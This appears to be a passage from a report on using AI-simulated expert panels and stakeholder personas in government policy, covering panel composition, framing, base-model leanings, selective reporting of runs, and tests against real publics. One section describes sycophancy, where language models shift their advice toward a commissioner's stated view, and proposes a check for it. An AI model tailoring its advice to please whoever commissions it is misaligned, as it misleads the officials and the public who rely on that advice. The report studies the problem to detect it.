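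Researchers have long studied how public officials vote without asking them, and simulating those votes for research is not very different. Seeking advice from an AI copy of someone is another matter, even when the person is a public figure, as with the AI copies of ministers offered to British officials. A government that wants to put a living expert's name on a panel seat should ask first, show the expert the persona and sample answers, and correct whatever the expert says is wrong. If the expert refuses, the government can still cite the published work, but it should remove the name.

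An expert might be able to check 20 sample answers in an afternoon, which is far less time than joining a panel would take. But an expert who approves those 20 might still disagree with the next one. If a decision depends on what the expert thinks, an official can email the expert to ask.

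## Who chooses the schools that are simulated, and how does the choice shape the advice?

Even if every persona on a synthetic panel matched its real expert perfectly, someone would still have chosen which experts to simulate. A minister or committee chair usually chooses the experts for a human panel, but the official who commissions a synthetic panel shares that choice with the tool's designer and the base model's maker. An automatic filter sometimes affects the selection too, and the official may not know what effect each of these had.

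### Who fills the seats

The commissioning official has the most visible influence on which schools are simulated. A user of the German energy system can change the number of experts and their fields by editing the prompt, and Ross and Ross note that the prompt can also guide the panel towards certain kinds of scenario. This would save time for a modeller who only needs futures with little hydrogen, but a ministry that has already decided to invest in hydrogen could also use it to get a panel that predicts hydrogen will succeed.

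The designer often chooses who is on the panel before any official sees the tool. For *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harm from AI systems, GPT-4 generated a long list of stakeholders, and the designers cut it to four for each use of AI. The four for AI that diagnoses disease are patients, marginalised patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution. Doctors are not a separate group, although they would have to act on the diagnosis.

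Designers also decide how the personas interact. *More Is Not More* (2026) compares personas that each develop a view alone, over three turns, with personas that respond to one another. About 80% of the clusters of similar opinions in each version had no close match in the other. Two tools with the same personas could therefore give an official quite different arguments.

The model's maker influences who is on the panel whenever a designer lets the model invent members or fill in their details. In *The Empty Chair* (2025), GPT-4o reads a transcript of students discussing their university's sustainability policies and creates three stakeholders who are missing from the conversation. The designers didn't rely on the model to include a sceptic, because their prompt requires at least one stakeholder with little interest in sustainability.

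Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, built 1,000 simulated voters for each US state. The simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, taken from census data. For the others, a model added details such as income and occupation, then political views and hobbies, or wrote a free description of the person. The more the model wrote, the further the simulated voters moved to the left, though nobody had asked for a liberal electorate. With the fullest personas, Llama 3.1 70B had every state voting Democratic in 2024, although Donald Trump actually won 31 of them. A designer who writes "retired steelworker from Ohio" and lets the model fill in the rest could get the same drift without noticing.

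### A filter that removes critics

The Bank of Italy study used automatic filters to choose its simulated forecasters. Iadisernia and Camassa searched a public collection of personas for terms related to monetary policy. Software then removed descriptions that named a real person, leaving about 200,000, and near-duplicates, leaving about 43,000. GPT-4o-mini judged three times whether each remaining persona dealt with the euro area, engaged seriously with monetary policy and was neutral. The majority verdict decided which personas to keep, leaving 2,368.

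A persona failed the neutrality test if its description expressed an opinion. The instructions list warning signs such as "skeptical of", "a critic of" and "optimistic about", and loaded words such as "reckless". Two people rated 50 personas by hand and largely agreed with the model, so the filter seems to have worked as intended.

It is reasonable to require neutrality when forecasting inflation, because an analyst with a cause to promote may skew the forecast. On a policy panel, the same filter would remove the people whose objections officials most need to hear. One rejected persona, a technologist who thinks that central banks hold back growth by manipulating financial markets, failed all three tests, but a euro-area specialist with the same opinion would have failed on neutrality alone.

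A persona who discusses targets for money growth passes the monetary policy test, but advocating those targets means failing the neutrality test. A panel chosen this way could therefore include scholars who study monetarism but nobody who supports it.

The filter also treats supporters and opponents of current policy differently. Suppose one economist "studies how the 2% inflation target steadies expectations" and another "is sceptical of the 2% inflation target". Both probably have a view of the target, but only the second description states it. People who agree with existing policy can often describe their work without stating a position, so a test for neutral language tends to keep them.

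Even the earlier steps affect the balance between schools. Removing personas that mention names would exclude an economist described as a follower of Milton Friedman. Removing near-duplicates may leave a school that has thousands of similar personas with only a few more seats than a tiny one. A designer who wants dissent on a policy panel would have to list the schools first, then filter within each one only for expertise.

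### Two seats changed on an ethics panel

The most direct test of panel composition comes from Hazem Zohny, an ethicist at the University of Oxford. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, describes ADEPT, a system that stages debates between personas with different moral outlooks. He ran it on an invented crisis in an English health system that has 32 ventilators and expects 58 patients who need one within 72 hours. Each panel had to recommend one of four rules:

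1. Give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess everyone every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if its user gets much worse.
2. Rank patients by their chance of survival. If patients tie for the last ventilator, hold a lottery, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
3. Allocate ventilators once, by chance of survival, and never take one away to give to another patient.
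4. Follow the first rule, but add a point to the scores of essential workers.

OpenAI's o3 played all the personas. A file for each one set out its main principle, the questions it asks, how it decides and which arguments it avoids. The personas made opening statements, answered one another and voted in a secret ballot. Zohny ran two panels of six personas, four of which sat on both. The second panel replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, who stresses relationships and trust, with a legal adviser and a deontologist, who judges actions by duties and rules.

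| Persona | Vote on panel 1 | Vote on panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Rule 2 | Rule 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Consequentialist (judges by results) | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Virtue ethicist (judges by character) | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Rule 2 | |
| Care ethicist | Rule 2 | |
| Deontologist | | Rule 3 |
| Legal adviser | | Rule 2 |

Both panels chose Rule 2 by four votes to two, but for different reasons. On the first panel, the Catholic bioethicist objected that taking a ventilator from one patient to help another comes close to intentional killing, and the care ethicist feared that it would damage families' trust. The consequentialist disagreed, calculating that Rule 1 would save six to nine more people.

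On the second panel, the legal adviser argued that English law gives no support for withdrawing treatment purely to help someone else. The consequentialist now counted lawsuits, staff leaving and lost public trust among the harms of Rule 1, and switched to Rule 2. The deontologist rejected Rule 2 because the extra lottery tickets treat people unequally. The virtue ethicist moved to Rule 3, arguing that connecting a ventilator is a promise to the patient and family.

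Zohny writes in the abstract that the new membership changed the final positions of four personas who sat on both panels. The published votes show only three changes, because the disability-rights advocate chose Rule 2 both times. If all four had kept their original votes, Rule 2 would still have come first on the second panel, but with three votes instead of four, and no majority.

It is less clear that the new members caused the changes, because Zohny ran each panel only once and o3's answers vary by chance. If each continuing persona had a 50% chance of voting differently when the same panel was rerun, at least three of the four would change their votes 31% of the time. If each had a 20% chance, that would happen less than 3% of the time. Finding out which chance is closer to the truth would require rerunning the first panel several times.

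The personas' explanations don't settle the matter. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a short account by Zohny, says the nurse changed sides after the legal adviser explained the consequences of withdrawal. But the nurse's quoted reasons are about the patient's treatment and the bond with staff, not the law. The consequentialist assigned a number to the value of public trust without explaining its source, and Zohny describes its reasoning as "adaptively convenient". He also accepts that Rule 2 may have won twice because o3 tends to favour options that seem fair or uncontroversial.

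ADEPT offers good evidence that a panel's membership affects which arguments come up, since the law and the deontologist's objection became prominent only when the panel included someone to raise them. The evidence that membership affects votes is suggestive, and both panels recommended the same policy.

### One extra seat can reverse the advice

When a panel gives numbers, the effect of its composition can be worked out with simple arithmetic. In an invented example, a government is considering a rise in the minimum wage and will accept job losses of less than 1% among the workers affected. One school of economists expects employers to cut jobs by 3%, a second expects no change, and a third expects jobs to rise by 0.5% because better pay will help employers fill vacancies.

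The panel has six seats, and its estimate is the plain average. If each school has two seats, the average is

(2 × −3 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.5) / 6 = −0.83%

The table gives the result for other ways of dividing the seats.

| Seats for the first, second and third schools | Average change in jobs | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | −0.83% | Yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1.42% | No |
| 4, 1, 1 | −1.92% | No |
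| 1, 1, 4 | −0.17% | Yes |

Moving a single seat from the third school to the first reverses the advice, even though no expert's view has changed. Using the median instead makes the panel even more sensitive to how seats are allocated. The median is 0% when each school has two seats and −3% when the first school has four.

None of the schools expects a loss of 0.83% either. That figure reflects how the panel's seats were divided among the schools as much as it reflects the labour market, and it hides their disagreement over whether there would be a serious loss or none.

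### Should seats follow numbers, track record or range?

One option is to give each school seats in proportion to its number of adherents. If 80% of labour economists belonged to the second school, it would get about five of the six seats. This keeps small, vocal groups from dominating the panel, but someone has to decide who counts as a labour economist, and many economists belong to no school. Popular schools can also be wrong, and a new school with better evidence would get few seats at first.

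Organisers could instead allocate seats to schools by track record. Some organisers of human panels already give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough record for two broad schools. It draws on 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals and identifies 1,056 where economists who favour government intervention would expect a different result from those who favour markets. Of the 878 cases where one side was right, the interventionists were right in 58% and the market side in 42%.

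On that record, a panel should keep both sides. The figures are approximate because language models supplied the predictions for each side, though two economics professors accepted at least 93% of the classifications they checked. Journals may also publish some kinds of results more readily than others.

Track records are harder to use for personas than for people. If a simulated market economist does badly on the test questions, that may be because the base model simulated the school poorly rather than because the school is wrong. Schools of ethics have no track record at all, since no later event will show whether a deontologist was right about how to allocate ventilators.

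The remaining option is to cover the range of views, regardless of how much support each has. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), each simulated group of five has one persona from each cluster of viewpoints on the topic. Before a persona joins, a model infers the person's priorities from the persona's description, to check that it expresses the intended view. The stakeholder prompt in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) goes further and specifies ten people "in pairs who have opposing interests".

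Giving each side equal seats on a panel can create false balance, the impression that experts are evenly split when they aren't. Suppose 95 of 100 toxicologists think a pesticide is safe at a certain dose and five think it isn't. A panel with one persona from each side would make them look evenly divided. Pairing opponents also suits disputes between two interests better than disputes among three or more. If nearly everyone affected by a policy agrees about it, a prompt that requires opposing pairs will still produce opponents.

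The best way to choose schools depends on what the official wants from the panel. If the official wants objections, a wide range of schools matters most, because a good objection is useful even if only one expert in 20 would raise it. If the official wants an estimate, the schools' track records are the best guide where they exist, and the number of experts in each school is the fallback. A vote is the hardest case, because the result looks like a measure of support among experts but mostly reflects which schools were included.

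In the minimum-wage example, the government could avoid the problem by reporting each school's estimate instead of an average. It could say that one school expects a loss of 3%, another no change and the third a gain of 0.5%, and give the evidence for each view and roughly how many economists hold it. Ministers would still have to choose which school to believe, but they would do so knowingly.

### Questions, options and briefings

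A panel with a fair mix of schools can still give slanted advice because of framing, meaning the wording, options and background given to the personas. The question "How many jobs would a higher minimum wage eliminate?" assumes that it would eliminate some, and a persona told to reply with a single number can't dispute that assumption. Ambiguous wording can be as harmful as slanted wording, as when simulated experts misread the ransom question.

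Fixed options restrict the answers in a similar way. Several of Zohny's personas wanted to change the rules they were voting on. The nurse proposed giving each patient a trial of five to seven days on a ventilator, and the disability-rights advocate wanted recalibrated survival scores and a much larger role for the lottery, but the ballot had no space for either idea.

The options also contained a gap that no persona seems to have questioned. The first and fourth rules allow staff to move a ventilator from one patient to another, the third forbids it, and the second doesn't mention it. Yet most supporters of the second rule chose it because they believed it would prevent such moves, and Zohny's abstract describes it that way too. A human committee would probably have asked the organiser what the rule meant before voting. The abstract also calls the winning policy a lottery, but the lottery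 would only be used to break a tie for the last of the 32 ventilators.

A briefing can favour one side even if everything in it is true. For example, the policy statement in the Bank of Italy's prompts gives the European Central Bank's (ECB's) account of the economy and the reasons for its decision. That is sensible preparation for predicting inflation, but a panel asked whether the ECB had made the right decision would also need its critics' account.

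The way a briefing attributes its arguments can also affect the advice. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated citizens in five of the six models tested changed their minds more often when an argument came from an expert than when the same argument came from another participant. An official who credits one side's case to "leading economists" and the other's to "campaigners" may therefore tilt the result.

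Finally, the designer may require the panel to agree, as Ross and Ross did. The three schools of minimum-wage economists would then have to settle on something like "a small loss of jobs". Two of them think that answer is wrong in direction or size, and the third thinks it is far too optimistic.

### The base model's own leanings

Every persona on a single-model panel also shares the model's leanings. Lee and colleagues measured one of these by asking 20 models to predict the direction of the published findings. Seventeen of the models were more accurate when the evidence supported the interventionist side. The average gap in accuracy was 8.5 percentage points for models with private weights, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and 14.2 points for openly available ones. The gap was widest in healthcare, at 20.2 points, and was only 1.0 point in trade.

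Part of this gap may come from ordinary guessing. The interventionist answer was right more often in this set of questions, so a model that guesses the more common answer when uncertain will do better on questions where that answer is correct. The overall lean is small: when the models' predictions matched one of the two sides, they matched the interventionist side 59.5% of the time, and that side was right in 57.7% of cases. But a panel run on most of these models would be more likely to miss a real job loss from a minimum-wage rise than to miss a real job gain.

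A model maker's training decisions affect the size of the gap. In the openly available model Qwen 3-8B, the gap was 9.9 points before the model was trained to follow instructions and 20.3 points afterwards. Newer models don't all lean the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.3 points more accurate when the evidence supported the market side, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost even. A measurement of one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Adding an example finding to the prompt did not reliably correct the lean.

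A model may also weigh goals differently from an official. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) had GPT-4o mini act as a minister or central bank governor and score economic policies from 0 to 100, given forecasts of their effects. Higher unemployment lowered the score by 16 points on average, and higher inequality or environmental harm by about 14. Higher inflation lowered it by only 7, and faster growth raised it by only 3. Even when the model acted as a central bank governor, unemployment affected its scores more than inflation did.

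These weights depend partly on the size of the changes Chupilkin picked. The difference between fast and slow growth was 1.5 percentage points, and a bigger difference might have given growth more weight. Unemployment also had the largest effect on scores from the four other models he tested, but their average scores for the same stimulus packages ranged from 49 to 64. All five models are now old, so the method is more useful than the numbers. An official could run the same test on a current model before using it to simulate a panel.

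Studies of political bias find a similar lean in general conversation. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones by 12.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 23.5 points for Mistral Large 3, with other models in between. Three AI models classified the answers, and they may share the lean they were judging. The country where a model is developed may also matter. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) found that most models lean only slightly on economic topics, but two Chinese models, Qwen and GLM, strongly favour socialist positions.

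A synthetic panel won't necessarily side with the left. US agencies must publish most proposed regulations and invite comments before finalising them. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gave models proposed regulations, asked how they should change, and compared the answers with what real commenters had written. Most models agreed more with commenters from government than with any other group, sharing up to 68% of their claims, and least with labour unions, sharing as little as 26%. Giving the models personas didn't remove the pattern.

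A model can give great weight to unemployment in Chupilkin's test and still miss most of what unions say about a particular regulation. This may be because unions often argue from what happens in specific workplaces, while Spangher and colleagues found that the models' comments were general and lacked that kind of experience. An official can't predict from a single label such as "left-leaning" which way a panel will err on the question at hand. Asking the base model directly, without personas, gives a better idea, because simulated debates often end up at the model's own answer.

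### Agreement with the commissioner

Language models also tend to agree with opinions their users express, which researchers call sycophancy. A briefing that begins "The minister is committed to raising the minimum wage" may therefore shift all three schools toward the minister's view, including the one meant to object. Spangher and colleagues found a closeness to government commenters, but this is only indirect evidence of such a shift, since those commenters are usually not the agency that wrote the regulation.

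A commissioner can easily check whether the panel is repeating the minister's opinion by running it twice, once with a briefing that says the minister supports the policy and once with a briefing that says the minister opposes it. If the advice changes, the panel is partly doing so. Deleting the minister's view from the briefing helps, but the panel may still be able to infer it from the wording of the question.

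Human advisers flatter too, particularly consultants who hope for another contract, and governments sometimes choose advisers for their views, as with the US climate panel. But a human adviser who gives in to pressure has to put their name to the result. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes that whoever commissions a simulation should not control the checks on its validity, especially if they have an interest in the result. Under that rule, a labour ministry could commission the minimum-wage panel, but a statistics office or university would test it.

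### Ten panels for the price of lunch

Almost anyone could run ten synthetic panels and publish only the one they liked, which few governments could afford to do with human panels. Ten runs of Lorenz and Fritz's malware panel on GPT-5.1 would cost about $17 and take less than an hour.

Suppose a panel with a given set of personas supports a policy in one run out of five, because of chance variation in the model's answers. The chance that at least one of n independent runs supports it is

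1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

Over ten runs, the chance of finding at least one supportive panel is 89%. The table shows how this chance varies with the policy's level of support.

| Share of panels that support the policy | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 67% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

An official who publishes only the supportive run could truthfully say that a panel of simulated experts backed the policy. If all ten runs were public, readers would probably see about two in favour and eight against.

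Changing the set-up between runs gives even more room for choice. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, simulated the survey answers of 85 real people in 252 ways, varying the model, the amount of personal information in the prompt, the way he presented the questions, and the settings for randomness or reasoning effort. A careful researcher might make any of these choices.

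He then looked at the correlation between belief that the world is just and gut feelings about Black and white Americans. It was 0.26 among the real people but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across set-ups among the simulated ones, so a researcher could have reported a strong link in either direction or none at all. The set-up closest to the real result gave 0.24, but raising its randomness setting by one step changed the result to −0.18.

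Cummins also tested how easily someone could make a simulation look good. He repeatedly split the real participants into two halves and checked whether the simulations or the second half came closer to the correlation in the first. On average, only 45% of the simulation set-ups came closer than the second half. But at least one set-up did so in 99.7% of the splits, so someone who tried every set-up and reported the best could nearly always claim that simulated people were more accurate than real ones. The participants were members of the public and the models are no longer current, but a simulated panel of experts involves the same kinds of choices, plus others such as the seats and the voting rule.

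Officials can report selectively without being dishonest. An official who gets a strange result may look for a mistake in the prompt, fix it and run the panel again, but has less reason to look for one when the result is as expected. After a few rounds, the published results will tend to match the commissioner's view even if the model isn't biased. The remedy is to write down the personas, wording, model and number of runs in advance, and to report every run, including those from before a correction.

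### Publishing the seats and changing them

Much of this criticism applies to human panels too, as supporters of synthetic panels can fairly reply. Someone also chooses the members of a human panel, and Zohny points out that an ethics committee normally considers a case with only one mix of members. Many governments publish the names of their advisers, but not the names of the people they considered and rejected. With a synthetic panel, they can publish every persona, prompt and vote, then change the members to see whether the advice changes.

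In the minimum-wage example, there are ten ways to divide six seats so that each school has at least one. The estimated job loss is under 1% in all but the three that give the first school at least half the seats. A report that included this result would be far more useful than one that gave only a single panel's average. Ministers would learn that the advice depends on how seriously they take the first school, and could focus on examining its evidence.

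In practice, designers seldom explain their choices so fully. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 AI studies that used personas and found that only 35% discussed whether the personas were representative, and 43% targeted just a general population. These were research papers, where describing methods is routine. In Batzner and colleagues' checklist, designers state the task, the population, the source of the personas and how others can reproduce the work. Luo and colleagues warn that the choices behind a simulation are largely invisible by the time it reaches lawmakers, and they want the official record to name who commissioned it, who selected the scenarios and who validated it.

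Publishing the list of personas doesn't reveal the base model's leanings, because the makers of most leading models don't disclose their training in detail. It also doesn't reveal unreported runs, unless someone independent keeps the logs. Changing which schools are on the panel tests only the schools that somebody thought of. Zohny gives the example of an Indigenous health advocate, without whom a panel on medical care might never discuss certain injustices.

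Outsiders can help with that last problem if they have the files. Zohny has put ADEPT's code, personas and transcripts online, so an Indigenous health organisation that objects to his ventilator panels could write its own persona, add it to a panel and publish the new debate alongside the old one.

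## Can simulated stakeholders stand in for the people a policy affects?

Simulated stakeholders can suggest objections that officials have overlooked, but they are poor evidence of what the public thinks. The most thorough test so far is *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, by researchers at KAIST and Seoul National University in South Korea. Between August and October 2026, they used six language models to test separately whether personas' responses match the opinions of the groups they represent and whether discussion changes those responses. They then compared the whole process with a real panel of citizens.

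### Do personas hold their group's opinions?

The researchers took 640 Korean personas from a public collection, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The questions came from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each, which publish results by demographic group.

The simulated share of a group choosing a position was off by an average of 29 percentage points with GPT-6-sol, the main model. The table shows some of the results.

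| Position | Group | Real people | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment even if growth slows | Middle school or less | 87% | 86% |
| Protect the environment even if growth slows | Postgraduate education | 68% | 98% |
| Build flood and heat defences before expanding renewables | Middle school or less | 50% | 100% |
| Help families with tax breaks rather than cash | Men | 57% | 19% |
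| Help families with tax breaks rather than cash | Women | 56% | 3% |

Across 110 comparisons between groups, the personas got the direction of the difference right in 49 and wrong in 51, with ten ties, which is about as accurate as guessing. On the environment, the least educated personas matched real people almost exactly, but the most educated ones were 30 points too high. A ministry using them would have concluded that educated Koreans care more about the environment than less educated ones, when the survey showed the opposite. On tax breaks, the personas showed a gap between men and women that hardly exists.

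Personas with a full life story did no better than those with only sex, age, education and region. The average gap on the eight questions was 41 points without a persona, 30 with those four details, and 31 with a full life story. All six models were off by 23 to 31 points, and American personas did no better when compared with American surveys.

The personas were also too alike. Given the surveys' original lists of eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same top two 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

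### Does discussion change their minds?

For the second test, the researchers put six personas in a group, three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every persona read the whole discussion so far and spoke once. The researchers also asked each persona privately for its position before the discussion and after every round.

The transcripts look like real deliberation. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides, and they responded to one another more in later rounds. They also gave almost twice as many distinct reasons by the end as in their first turn.

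But most of the movement didn't depend on the other personas. The researchers repeated the exercise with each persona seeing only its own earlier statements, and the groups ended up in nearly the same place. With or without discussion, an average of 5.7 of the six personas ended up supporting putting the environment before growth. The other personas had some effect in individual groups, mainly on the one question that had divided the personas from the start.

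A small change to the prompt mattered far more. When the first prompt reminded each GPT-6-sol persona which side it had chosen, the share changing sides fell from 48% to zero. A designer can therefore make a simulated public look open-minded or stubborn with one sentence. Readers won't be able to tell from the transcript, because groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as other groups for reasoning, respect and responding to others.

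### A real panel on two nuclear reactors

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Researchers built 498 simulated citizens from the records of people who had answered the first survey, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read a short summary of each side's case, then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six.

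The table shows support for finishing the reactors among those who took a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
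| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority against. Every model gave the correct outcome when asked directly, so ignorance of the result doesn't explain the difference. Giving the plant a fictional name, to keep this knowledge from interfering, moved no model more than two points closer to the real panel's result.

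The simulated citizens ranked groups more accurately than they had in the survey test. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models identified the more supportive one in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. Giving the models each person's party may have helped, as it did in the simulations of the European Parliament. But their estimates of each group's support were still off by an average of 10 to 32 points.

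People join a deliberative poll to hear from other citizens, but GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens gave little weight to one another's arguments. The same argument against a persona's position persuaded 18% of them when it was labeled as another participant's, 75% when it had no label, and 93% when it was labeled as the persona's own last statement.

The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which lasted three days and included expert presentations and questions. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A fuller simulation might match the later stages better, but five of the six models were already clearly wrong before any information or discussion. The researchers argue against using simulated participants to represent the public in policy decisions. They see more promise in using simulated participants to bring out arguments, but had no data on real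 people's arguments to test this.

### What happens where the model has read less?

Most tests of simulated publics use American or European surveys. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025), a study from the London School of Economics, compared real answers from people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with synthetic answers generated by GPT-4. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The questions covered sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation in the labour force.

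On average, the synthetic answers were reasonably similar to the real ones in all three countries, a better result than the Korean one. The correlation between synthetic and real answers tended to be weaker for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The synthetic respondents were more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones in all three countries, but the gap was smaller in the two Gulf states. A model can therefore be less biased overall in a country and still be worse at predicting which answers are common there.

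This bias matters most when a policy is meant to fix the problem that the model understates. A finance ministry that tested a savings campaign on synthetic citizens could conclude that people already understand compound interest and don't need the campaign. GPT-4 is now an old model, and both Gulf states are wealthy, so the study doesn't show how well current models would simulate people in a poor country with little writing online.

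### How an accurate average can hide a minority

Suppose a council asks residents to rate, from 0 to 10, a plan to close the high street to cars. Ninety per cent give it 7. The other 10%, who can't walk far from a parking space, give it 0. Simulated residents give it only 6s and 7s.

| Rating | Real residents | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 70% |
| 7 | 90% | 30% |
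| Average | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The averages are identical, so the simulation would get a perfect score on a test that compared only averages. The council would then close the street, believing that everyone was mildly in favour.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* attempts to catch this kind of error. A digital twin here is a virtual copy of a group's opinions. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes the test. A real group answers a policy question. A model receives the group's demographic details and its answers to earlier questions, then predicts what share of the group will give each answer to the new one. The evaluators compare the predicted shares with the real ones, including those for unpopular answers.

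There are several ways to score such a comparison. A common one, total variation distance, adds up the differences between the real and simulated shares and halves the total:

distance = ½ × Σ |real share − simulated share|

It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. In the high-street example it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.6), or 0.7, so the simulation does badly.

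Even this score can miss a small minority. Suppose 98% of the public support a ban on plastic straws, 2% oppose it because they can't drink without one, and the simulated public supports it unanimously. The distance between the real and simulated publics is only 0.02. In the Korean study, two random samples of the same public would typically be 0.03 apart, so an evaluator couldn't distinguish this error from sampling noise. To find it, they would have to score disabled people as a separate group, and so would need to know in advance that the policy affects them differently.

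Testing simulated stakeholders also requires enough real answers from the people they represent to compare with. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes a study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues in which all the models represented Mormons and widows poorly. The framework can show an official where a model fails, but eWEEK notes that there is no agreement on how accurate a model must be, or on whether synthetic opinion belongs in policymaking at all.

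### Personas as prompts for a real discussion

If people use simulated stakeholders only to find gaps in their own thinking, the simulations don't have to represent anyone accurately. *The Empty Chair* tried this in a three-day assembly of 19 students on how their university should cut its emissions. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about the environment. Suyash Fulay and Deb Roy of MIT, who designed the simulation tool, had watched students at an earlier assembly struggle to act out assigned roles convincingly.

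The students met in groups of four or five to draft questions for a panel of experts. For half an hour the tool only transcribed their discussion. Then it presented personas of people missing from the conversation, often a local shop owner or a member of the university's maintenance staff. The students picked one and read its objections and what it said they had left out. One simulated shop owner objected that the group had talked about student activism and hardly mentioned what the plans would cost local businesses.

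That objection influenced the questions on the students' final lists. One group asked whether smaller institutions could afford sustainable practices, and another asked how the university's policies would affect nearby businesses. Students agreed strongly that the tool had started discussions about missing perspectives. They were less impressed by the questions it wrote for them, which some found too general or already on their list. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions too, so Fulay and Roy don't attribute the change to the tool.

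One student warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices by acting as "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that it list missing points without inventing people to make them. Others liked the personas' life stories because they made the concerns feel real. Fulay and Roy conclude that organisers should present the tool as a way to start discussion and shouldn't treat its personas as authentic representatives. The university could also have invited a real shop owner and maintenance worker, since both were close by. Perhaps the best result of such a session would be a list of people to invite to the next one.

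Yu and McKinley (2024), in *Synthetic Participatory Planning of Shared Automated Electric Mobility Systems*, gave simulated stakeholders a much larger role, using them to plan a network of shared, self-driving electric vehicles for Montreal. In their method, a language model creates a team of stakeholders. The team agrees on problems, goals and constraints, proposes several plans, and ranks them by weighted scores, as the simulated stakeholders in the German energy study did.

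Yu and McKinley report that simulating stakeholders produced a more comprehensive plan than simulating a single expert did, and one that was easier to control. They call it a promising way to make planning more inclusive at low cost. But a language model generated both plans, and no Montreal resident judged either. The more comprehensive plan may cover more of what residents care about, or just more of what the model predicts they care about. Comparing the results with those of a real planning process, as Yu and McKinley suggest, would answer this question.

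A model can also help real people take part. Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Townhall*, had 200 people learn about a street redesign and then talk to two AI personas, one that answered factual questions and one that raised trade-offs. Participants who had watched a narrated 360-degree video remembered more than those who had read a web page, and were more likely to bring up who would benefit. The participants were playing residents of an invented city, so the redesign would not affect them, but they formed their own opinions with the personas' help.

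### When a simulated opinion passes for a real one

In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a billion-dollar New York start-up, which had put the question to AI-generated personas. Key reports that the story didn't at first disclose this, and that critics objected once it became known.

Simulated results that fit what readers already believe are the most likely to circulate as fact, because readers have little reason to look up the source. A sentence like "62% of patients support the plan" doesn't show whether anyone asked a patient. A government department may label the figure as simulated in its own report, but a minister can leave out the label when repeating the number in an interview, and a newspaper that quotes the minister will have no way of knowing the figure was simulated.

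Jon Nash, whose company Prime Radiant builds synthetic respondents for political campaigns, told Key that synthetic evidence is in very little demand in policy because it lacks credibility. Officials who do use it therefore have a reason to be vague about where their numbers came from.

### Real consultations fail too

Supporters of simulation can reply that real consultations are often unrepresentative and easy to manipulate. For example, in 2023 the UK government consulted on banning tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 and on restricting vapes, including disposable ones. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that it received 118,756 responses, and that the health department judged 90,835 of them (76%) to be fraudulent responses sent by automated programs.

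In the journal *Tobacco Control*, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined fraudulent responses to a UK consultation on disposable vapes (University of Bath, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation*, 2026). All but two of the fraudulent responses answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes (Bot Mutiny, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation*, 2026). Maani and Gilmore couldn't identify the sender or check for themselves the department's classification of the responses as fraudulent.

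IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* reports that 79.6% of the genuine responses supported the restrictions. If the department had counted every response, support would have been no higher than about 19%.

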